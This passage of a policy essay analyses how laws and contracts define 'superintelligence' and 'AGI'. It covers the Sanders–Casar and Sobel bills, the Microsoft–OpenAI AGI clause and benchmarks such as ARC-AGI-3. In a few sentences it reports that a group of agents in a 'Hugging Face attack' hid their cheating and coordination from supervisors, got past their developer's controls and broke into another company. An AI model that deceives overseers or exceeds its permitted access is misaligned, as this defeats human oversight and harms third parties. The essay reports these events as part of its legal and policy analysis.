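Dropping "match" and "a broad range" improves the definition, but it still doesn't specify which people the system has to outperform. Suppose an evaluator divides cognitive work into forty domains and tests a model in each. The model outperforms an ordinary adult in thirty-four, a typical professional in eighteen and the leading expert in three. It exceeds "human" performance in most domains only if the comparison is with ordinary adults. An evaluator could also change the result without any change to the model by splitting computer programming into ten domains and merging the humanities into one.

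An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, narrows the category in another way. It would set up a programme to assess, among other things, progress towards superintelligence. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would look for systems that can work alone for long periods, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps rewrite themselves to escape human control. If a system must have all of these features, the definition can include AI that only equals people and still exclude an ordinary chatbot. Vague wording also matters less in this bill, because the definition guides government evaluators and does not create a serious crime.

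### Warning signs that already exist

The Sanders–Casar bill also has a category called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of them: deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It reports that Casar presented the bill as a ban on systems that display such characteristics. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for.

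It matters a great deal whether deception is grounds for a ban or only a warning sign, because some current systems arguably deceive people already. Axios notes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination from the people supervising them. That looks like deception. A regulator would investigate such a system if deception were a warning sign. If it were grounds for a ban, the developer would have to withdraw the system or remove the trait, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will never deceive anyone.

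In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release is good evidence for this, since it lists things that AI models can supposedly do already, including getting round restrictions to hack into computers, creating new viruses and automating research to build smarter AI. Sanders and Casar could reply that current systems are dangerous enough to stop. That position is respectable, but it is a case for banning or restricting some existing AI, and "superintelligence" is a misleading name for that AI.

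In November the bill was in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Democrats had just won control of both chambers in the midterms, which may improve the "long odds" the Associated Press gave the bill in September. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it and could then rewrite the definition.

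### The British ban

Sobel's bill uses a form-based word, "superintelligence", but defines it by a dangerous capability, the ability to neutralise or circumvent the authorities and so seriously damage national security. The definition doesn't compare AI with people, so a system could be mediocre at law, medicine and poetry and still be superintelligent if it could reliably get past the police and the security services.

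Sobel's approach avoids the question of which people a system has to beat, but it has its own problems. A program that designs nerve agents doesn't circumvent anyone by itself, although a terrorist who used it might. Whether the program qualifies depends on whether the definition counts only what the software can do alone or also what it can do with a user. The definition could also cover defensive tools, because a company that tests a government's networks by attacking them, with permission, needs AI that is good at getting past the government's defences.

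More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support Sobel's ban, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 15 September 2026). Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether the debate took place. The Commons usually deals with backbenchers' bills on Fridays, and many run out of time before they are debated. Even if it was debated, Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law without the government's support.

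### Four systems under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four systems. The leading model is one like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The group is about a thousand cooperating agents running on such a model, as in the Hugging Face attack. The last system is hypothetical and outperforms the best human experts in every field.

| Definition | Spam filter | Leading model of 2026 | Large group of agents | System beyond all experts |
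|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | No | Uncertain: which people, and which domains? | Uncertain: is the group one system? | Yes |
| Sobel bill | No | Uncertain: what tools may it use? | Uncertain: could it defeat a state? | Probably |
| Bostrom | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the margin is large |

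The five definitions agree only about the hypothetical system, and even that agreement is uncertain. The executive order borrows a definition that requires "human-defined objectives", so a system that chose its own objectives, the kind people fear most, might not count as super intelligence under the order. A court would probably avoid this absurd result by pointing out that people had set the system's training objectives.

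The leading model is the hardest case for the Sanders–Casar definition. It can write, translate, program and answer examination questions at least as well as most people, and that is surely a broad range of tasks. Whether it exceeds people in *most* domains depends on the choices made in the forty-domain example. Bostrom's definition is easier to apply, because a model that still makes odd mistakes at some ordinary tasks does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

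Whether a model counts as superintelligence under Sobel's definition depends on whether the evaluator tests it in a chat window or in a loop with internet access. The definition's use of the word "capability" suggests that the evaluator should judge what the model could do with suitable tools.

The group of agents raises the question of what counts as one system. The answer matters little under the executive order, since each agent qualifies separately. It could decide a case under the Sanders–Casar alternative about disempowering humanity, because a thousand agents together may be able to do that even if no single agent can. If a prosecutor has to show that one "system" has the capability, the developer's lawyer will argue that there were a thousand systems and that none was dangerous alone.

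The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that the agents met Sobel's definition, but it doesn't settle the question. The agents got past the technical controls of the company that built them and then broke into another company. Neither company is a state, and a breach at a platform for sharing AI models doesn't obviously amount to serious damage to national security. To find out whether a similar group of agents could defeat a state's defences, an official would need to test it against a much harder target, preferably in a simulation.

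### Twenty years in prison for an unclear crime

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a person who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The sponsors' first summary compared these penalties to those for developing nuclear weapons, though Landes thinks the comparison comes from press coverage. The comparison is awkward because people can usually recognise a nuclear weapon, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

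American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear. This void-for-vagueness doctrine rests on the constitutional right to due process. A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. It must also limit the discretion of police and prosecutors, who could otherwise use a loosely worded law against people they dislike.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that an Oklahoma law was too vague to enforce. The law required state contractors, on pain of criminal penalties, to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", but workers in the same trade earned different amounts, and nobody could tell where a locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" is similarly vague, because people differ even more in ability than Oklahoma's workers did in pay, and "domains" have no clearer borders than a locality.

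A law isn't void for vagueness merely because some cases are close. Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not when that fact is hard to prove. "Scores higher than the median lawyer on this examination" has a clear meaning, even if it might be expensive to establish. If the standard were "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains", a jury would have to decide what it meant before deciding whether a system met it.

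*Johnson v. United States* (2015) both helps and hurts the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill. A federal law imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on some people caught with guns if their earlier crimes had presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, regardless of what the defendant had done, and estimate how dangerous it was. The court struck down this provision but indicated that judges may generally apply words like "substantial risk" to real conduct. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to real systems, which evaluators can test. But nobody can test whether a system could disempower humanity, so a jury would have to imagine the attempt and estimate its chances, much as judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime.

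The penalty affects how much vagueness the courts accept. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it is more tolerant of unclear laws with civil penalties because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. It added that a law is easier to defend if it punishes only people who act knowingly, or if businesses can ask officials in advance what it means. The same definition of superintelligence might therefore be constitutional in a rule that required companies to notify a regulator but unconstitutional in one that sent their engineers to prison.

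Suppose an engineer takes the model that beat typical professionals in eighteen of forty domains and trains it on legal and accounting documents, and it now beats them in twenty-one. If "human" means a typical professional, she has developed superintelligence and could be in prison until the 2040s, but if it means a leading expert, her model is far below the threshold. Because her lawyer cannot tell her which reading a court would choose, a cautious one would advise her to stop at about fifteen domains.

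Some features of the bill would help an engineer trying to comply with it. The ban comes with a temporary pause on developing systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations, a threshold that is at least numerical. While the pause lasted, most work on models anywhere near the definition of superintelligence would be unlawful regardless of how a court read "human". Afterwards, she could ask before she acted, because developers would have to submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting and get its approval before releasing anything, according to Roll Call.

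But the ban also covers deployment, so the vague definition could apply to models companies released before the pause. If the ban took effect as soon as the bill became law, as the pause would, a company would have to decide, before the department existed to advise it, whether to withdraw its main product.

A court might also uphold the law by reading it narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after judges have tried every other way of interpreting it, they are supposed to choose the reading that favours the defendant. The bill could then cover only systems that beat the best human experts in most domains. Despite its broad wording, the ban would allow much of what its sponsors wanted to stop.

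### The sponsors' case for broad wording

Sanders and Casar have mostly defended the ban rather than its exact wording, but several of their arguments also support wording it broadly. Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the technology industry doesn't know where AI may go next. If the people building these systems cannot predict what they will be able to do, a precise list of forbidden abilities would probably omit the important one. He also compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic. If failing to ban a dangerous system could do that much harm, it makes sense to accept a definition that also bans some harmless ones.

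The sponsors also distrust the companies. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," Sanders said, and Casar argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Companies can design around a precise definition, like the developer who adds an approval button to an agent to escape a rule on autonomy. A regulator with a broad definition can respond to such workarounds as they appear.

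These are good arguments for giving a regulator wide powers to inspect, delay or refuse a system, because a company that the regulator wrongly stops for six months loses time and money but can appeal. They are much weaker arguments for a broadly worded crime, because an engineer who has spent a year in prison cannot get the year back. Congress could use a broad definition for what developers must show to the department and a much more precise one for what could put them in prison.

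Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' fears but did not endorse the ban. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees of AI companies did endorse the ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". That risk is a reason to ban the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't help anyone identify them.

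### One dialogue, two names

Sanders wants the United States and China to agree on a ban, which he compares to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US government announced that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US said both sides had accepted the name, but China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

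If the Americans are using the word as Trump's executive order does, the two names mean the same thing and diplomats can keep using both. The definition would become important if the talks produced an agreement to limit "super intelligence". Such an agreement would cover even spam filters under the order's definition, but under Bostrom's it would cover only systems that neither country may yet have. Translators would also have to choose between the usual Chinese term for AI and the one for superintelligence.

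## Can artificial general intelligence be defined precisely enough to trigger a legal duty?

For nearly seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The contract is a useful test of whether AGI can work as a legal trigger, because both companies had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. They revised the terms twice and then stopped making payments depend on AGI.

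### The charter's definition in a contract

The 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This wording is almost identical to the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

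The word "most" in the definition needs a unit. Suppose a country's workforce consists of 40 office workers who earn £60,000 a year and 60 builders and nurses who earn £30,000. An AI system outperforms all the office workers and none of the others. If work is measured by the number of workers, the system outperforms people at 40 per cent of it and is not AGI. If it is measured by wages, the share is 57 per cent (£2.4 million out of £4.2 million), so the system is AGI.

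Counting by wages has a further drawback. If firms start using the system and office pay falls by half as a result, the system's share drops to 40 per cent and it no longer counts as AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar measure for what he prefers to call transformative AI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes it as requiring AI to be good enough to get hired, without revealing what it is, for half of all jobs weighted by money. A drafter could avoid the falling-wage problem by using the wages of a fixed year, but the charter doesn't mention wages or specify a year.

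The two companies may also have meant different things by AGI. Fletcher and Khan quote Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point when AI can match human performance "at all tasks". A system that did three-quarters of paid work better than people, and the rest worse, would meet OpenAI's definition but not the one Suleyman describes.

The contract left OpenAI to decide when it had reached AGI. In 2023 the company explained that the six members of its nonprofit board would make this decision, and that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual, but he saw no legal impediment. He also thought the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute", because the board's mission might conflict with Microsoft's interest in profit.

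Microsoft's executives had few reservations when they negotiated the provision in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. A vague trigger is easy to accept when nobody expects it to matter. Legislators may also be tempted to accept one, because a duty that begins with AGI places no burden on anyone when they vote for it.

Outsiders can also invoke a vague trigger. In a 2024 complaint that HackerNoon reposted, Musk argued that OpenAI had reached the AGI threshold and was keeping the technology closed for profit. He cited Microsoft scientists who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk's lawyers could stress that this called GPT-4 an early version of AGI, and OpenAI's that it called GPT-4 incomplete, without either side disputing what GPT-4 had done.

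The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and help it if it comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is even harder to apply than the contract because it requires a forecast, and forecasts of AGI differ by years or decades depending on the definition. OpenAI would also have to judge its rival's values. The promise may be worth having as a statement of intent, but a court would struggle to say when OpenAI had broken it.

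### One hundred billion dollars

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from a report by The Information, which obtained the terms in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the older definition, so a system still had to outperform people at most valuable work.

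The way OpenAI raised money helps explain the figure. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The profit test therefore meant, roughly, that Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed.

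A profit threshold is an absurd way to define a kind of mind, because a mediocre chatbot might meet it with enough advertising, while a brilliant system might not if OpenAI gave it away. The threshold is sensible as a contract term, because the parties wanted to know when Microsoft had received enough for its investment, and profit is a good proxy for that. It would be a terrible proxy in a safety law, since a system can be dangerous long before it earns anything.

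Even with a dollar figure, the test left a lot to judgement. A system may have the "ability" to generate $100 billion before it has earned anything, so somebody would have to forecast prices, sales and costs. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it means for AGI to "generate" a profit. If accountants just add up a product's income and costs, they argue, the test only determines how long Microsoft gets to benefit. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so Microsoft's access could have lasted several years longer if the test required OpenAI to earn the money rather than just be able to earn it.

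### A panel, then a calendar

The next revision, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. It also made less of the agreement depend on AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would also last until AGI.

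The panel solved a real problem, because OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a claim it stood to gain from, but it did not settle how to define AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Experts may well be better than a company's directors at judging what a model can do, but without criteria they would have to decide for themselves how capable a model must be to count as AGI.

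The announced terms also had the panel act only after OpenAI declared AGI. That suited this contract, because OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft needed protection against that. A safety law would reverse the incentive. A developer facing new duties would prefer not to declare AGI, so a panel that had to wait for a declaration might never meet.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge thought so too. They are probably right, but the announcement doesn't mention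 the panel or the research methods, so part of the clause could remain in the unpublished contract.

| From | Test for AGI | Judge | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's wording | OpenAI's board | Which people, which work and how to count "most" |
| 2023 | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | Future profits, and which profits count |
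| October 2025 | Undisclosed | Expert panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | Nearly everything, as far as the public knows |
| April 2026 | None for the payments | Nobody | Nothing about AGI, for the payments |

These companies' decision to abandon the AGI trigger doesn't show that such a trigger can't work for anyone else. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through any cloud company. They were also dividing money, so they could replace AGI with a date and a cap. Lawmakers who worry about what AI can do can't substitute a date in the same way.

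### Grading performance and generality

Researchers have tried to make AGI measurable without reference to profits. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with two scales. One grades a system's performance against that of people, and the other distinguishes narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
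| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A program that predicts protein shapes can be superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they were general but not very good at most things. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached that level.

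This is a considerable improvement for a drafter. It specifies which people a system has to outperform, and it allows duties to increase by stages, so nobody has to decide in one step whether AGI has arrived. The law could require a report to the regulator at the competent level, for example, and an outside audit at the expert level.

"As good as the median skilled adult" is a much higher standard for some tasks than for others. Very few people can translate Welsh into Japanese, and the median person who can is extremely good at it. Nearly everyone can write a thank-you letter, so the median skill there is much lower. Fletcher and Khan add that the scheme doesn't settle which tasks count or how to sample them. Morris and colleagues discussed what a good set of tests should contain but did not supply one, and a regulator cannot apply a percentile without a test.

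### Ten abilities and their weights

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and supplies tests for it. The tests cover ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system needs 100 per cent to be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. The models were strong in knowledge but extremely weak at storing new memories.

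If a law covered only models that scored the full 100 per cent, the weights would not affect which models it covered, because a shortfall in any ability would exclude a model. A developer could then avoid the law very easily, by leaving its model slightly worse than people at recognising tunes. Lawmakers would probably choose a lower threshold for this reason, and then the weights would matter a lot.

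Suppose the pass mark is 80, and a model scores 90 in nine abilities and 10 in storing long-term memories. If *w* is the share of the total that goes to storing memories, and the other nine abilities divide the rest equally, the model's score is

90(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 90 − 80*w*.

| Weight for storing memories | Weight for each other ability | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 10.6% | 86 | AGI |
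| 10% | 10% | 82 | AGI |
| 20% | About 8.9% | 74 | Not AGI |

The same model gets a different verdict once the weight passes 12.5 per cent. Weighting every ability equally is also a choice, because it treats speed as exactly as important as reasoning and makes the score depend on how the list divides the mind into abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted storing and retrieving memories as one ability, the model's score would have risen from 82 to about 86.

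To choose weights sensibly, a drafter must know what the law is for. Someone worried about AI that works for months without supervision should give memory a large weight, because a system that forgets last week's work is less able to carry out a long plan. Memory could be almost ignored if the concern were cheating in exams. Requiring a minimum score in every ability would remove the need for weights, but then one weak ability would again exempt the whole system.

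Other researchers reject this approach. The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, because a developer can get high scores on familiar tasks by using enough training data. By that standard, even a model's perfect score in ten abilities might mainly reflect how much it had been trained on similar tasks.

Aguilera Briones tested how much such differences matter by judging one claim under several definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on psychological profiles, learning or a ladder of capabilities. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts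 may be wrong or out of date. But if a statute used "AGI" without defining it, a court would also have to choose between definitions that lead to different answers.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Much of the argument that followed was about ARC-AGI-3, a test that grew out of Chollet's work. Players have to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games by trying things, without instructions, and people can solve all of the games.

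According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same test. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

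Both scores can reasonably be defended. The standard harness is the better basis for comparison because it treats every company's model alike. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including The Next Web's own, for comparing that score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from the other harness.

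OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understated its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. If customers can use those settings, a score that includes them is a better guide to what the product can do. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

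Astra achieved a nearly perfect score on the test run by ARC Prize, which accepted that the model was remarkably efficient. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Yet ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### A law tied to one benchmark

Suppose a law had required a licence for any model that scored at least 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would have needed a licence with one harness but not with the other. If the law had not specified the harness, OpenAI would presumably have preferred the standard one, which gave the lower score. Companies like to publish their best scores, but this rule would give them a reason to produce lower ones.

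The law could require the regulator to test the model with the best widely available harness. This would give a more accurate measure of what the model can do, but a third party could release a better harness a year after the model's release and push the model over the threshold. The developer would then need a licence for a product it had not changed. A drafter who foresaw this problem could deal with it by fixing a testing date or giving developers a few months to comply.

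The pace of change is a more serious problem. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Lawmakers who saw those results could easily have thought that 80 per cent was years away. By September, one model was close to that score even with the less generous harness. Once all leading models pass a test, it no longer identifies the exceptional ones the law was meant to find.

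A statute that names only ARC-AGI-3 will become outdated when the test does. If the statute instead refers to whatever version ARC Prize currently publishes, a private foundation can change who needs a licence without the legislature's approval.

A single benchmark can also cover the wrong systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes a category for purpose-built systems entered in its competitions. A small program that could solve these games and do nothing else would need a licence if it scored 80 per cent. Using several tests would reduce this risk, but the regulator would again have to choose how to weight the results.

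### Whether a contested concept can be a legal one

The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, including art and democracy, "essentially contested". People who understand these words still disagree about what they apply to, because calling something art or democracy is partly a way of valuing it. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of the same features, without claiming that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. If this is right, more evidence about what models can do will not be enough to settle what counts as AGI.

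The reaction to Astra mostly fits this view, since people could accept both scores and still disagree about AGI. But when Knoop said that evidence was lacking "yet", he implied that more evidence could change his mind. Some of the disagreement may be the ordinary kind, in which people are waiting for better tests.

Lawyers can reply that they have never needed everyone to agree on what a word means. People mature at different ages, but a statute can make them adults at eighteen. Philosophers still argue about what death is, but American states generally allow doctors to declare it when all functions of the brain have irreversibly stopped. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day. Businesses also risk billions on vague terms, as in the many merger agreements that let a buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". Judges decide whether it has, and in *Akorn v. Fresenius*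 (2018), a Delaware court held for the first time that a buyer could withdraw on this ground. Casey's view that nothing prevented OpenAI's board from ruling on AGI reflects the same practical approach.

This reply is right that the law can stipulate a definition, and "scores at least 80 per cent on this version of this test, with this harness" is precise enough for almost any duty. But the comparisons show what makes a stipulated or vague term work. Age is easy to check and is a tolerable proxy for maturity, though some people mature late. Doctors have seen many deaths and have standard ways to confirm them. Judges who apply "reasonable care" can draw on thousands of earlier decisions. A panel on AGI would have no earlier cases, no accepted example and perhaps only one decision to make. A court ruling on a failed merger can also look back at what happened to the company, whereas a safety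 duty has to begin before the harm.

A panel could still work for a modest duty, such as sending a regulator the results of extra tests. A mistaken verdict would lose the developer some time and money, and the panel could build up a body of decisions. The panel would need to be able to examine a model without waiting for the developer to declare anything. It would also need to answer a question connected to the duty's purpose, such as whether a model can do a week of a software engineer's work without help, because each member could answer "Is this AGI?" using a different definition. For a duty enforced by prison sentences, the panel would also have to publish its criteria well in advance.

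Aguilera Briones would also ask of any such arrangement who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it from outside and who can revise it. The October 2025 panel does well on certification, since it was supposed to be independent, but outsiders could check little because its criteria were undisclosed. A government that copied its definition of AGI from a company would have the same problem unless it kept the power to revise the definition itself.

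## What is the case for keeping these terms?

The term "AGI" worked badly in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, but people also use it to argue, plan and campaign, and it may work better for those purposes. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas credits form-based terms with five benefits: they are familiar, they are intuitive, they encourage people to plan ahead, they don't depend on one engineering method, and they let the public examine what AI companies say they are trying to build. People have also long argued, without AGI in mind, that vague words can be useful in law.

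### Words people already know

Officials will meet "AGI" and "superintelligence" in OpenAI's charter, Musk's complaint and the Sanders–Casar bill, whatever terms specialists recommend. Anyone who coined a replacement would have to explain it to legislators, journalists and voters, and then persuade other specialists not to coin their own. The 69 terms in Maas's collection suggest that persuading specialists would be difficult. Form-based terms are also easy to picture. Most people have some idea what it would mean for a machine to think like a person or act by itself, but very few have any idea what 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations would mean.

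People can be familiar with a term without knowing what a speaker means by it. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks, warns that "superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many and that some critics regard "AGI" as marketing hype. One specialist quoted there dislikes "AGI" because it sounds specific, yet the specialist doesn't really know what it means. A familiar term may be worse than jargon, since a minister will probably ask what "transformative AI" means but may not ask about "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the company's emphasis on "AGI". He called it confusing because GPT-3, an early language model, was already general, though nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

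The guide's default term, "advanced AI", is plain and neutral, but people using it would have to explain which systems count as advanced. A familiar term at least lets people start discussing the subject.

### Planning ahead

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose, so little in it was useful when ChatGPT arrived. An official who had taken the idea of general AI seriously in 2021 would have had a reason to ask how the draft applied to a system with no particular purpose. Maas hopes for this kind of foresight. Lawmakers are always late if they react only to the latest model or accident. Discussing AGI lets them start early on measures that take years, such as training inspectors or negotiating a treaty.

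This benefit depends on AGI being feasible and fairly near, as Maas admits. As with fire insurance, some preparation makes sense without certainty, provided officials don't neglect the harm existing systems already do. A more awkward objection is that talking about AGI may bring it closer. The 2023 guide warns that if more people believe AGI is possible, some may start trying to build it and others may try harder. A rival government that took Trump's UN remark about winning superintelligence literally would be unlikely to slow down. The guide adds that this concern has mattered less since late 2022, because the field has had enormous attention anyway.

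Form-based terms also have the advantage of applying to a system however engineers build it. A law about large language models would miss a system that engineers built by simulating a brain, or by a method nobody has invented yet. A law about "AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks" would cover both. But that definition only covers general systems, so it could miss a collection of Drexler's narrow services that did the same work.

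### Holding companies to their stated goals

The argument from public scrutiny is stronger because it applies even if nobody ever builds AGI. If a company announces that it will dam a river, residents can object without proving that the dam will hold, but they do need to call it a dam. Similarly, Maas argues, people can use the AI companies' own words to ask whether they want what the companies are aiming for, whether they would prefer something else, and what guarantees they should demand. They can do this without accepting that the technology is inevitable.

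On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched an objection of this kind, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* notes that many leading companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within a decade. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

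More than 700 people had signed the open letter on superintelligence at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000 and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, a papal adviser on AI and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. A letter about "highly capable foundation models" would probably not have attracted all these people.

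They did not all see the same definition, though. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". The statement's own preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Both versions specify which people a system has to beat, which the Sanders–Casar definition leaves open. But a system that beat every human at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would be superintelligence under the press release's definition and not under the preamble's. Newspaper readers saw other versions. AFP described AI "capable of outsmarting humans", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described AI "vastly more capable than humans".

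Some signatories had something else in mind. In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "by definition" a power people could neither understand nor control, although neither definition mentions understanding or control. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, thinks that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". AI could do all of that without outperforming anyone at most cognitive tasks.

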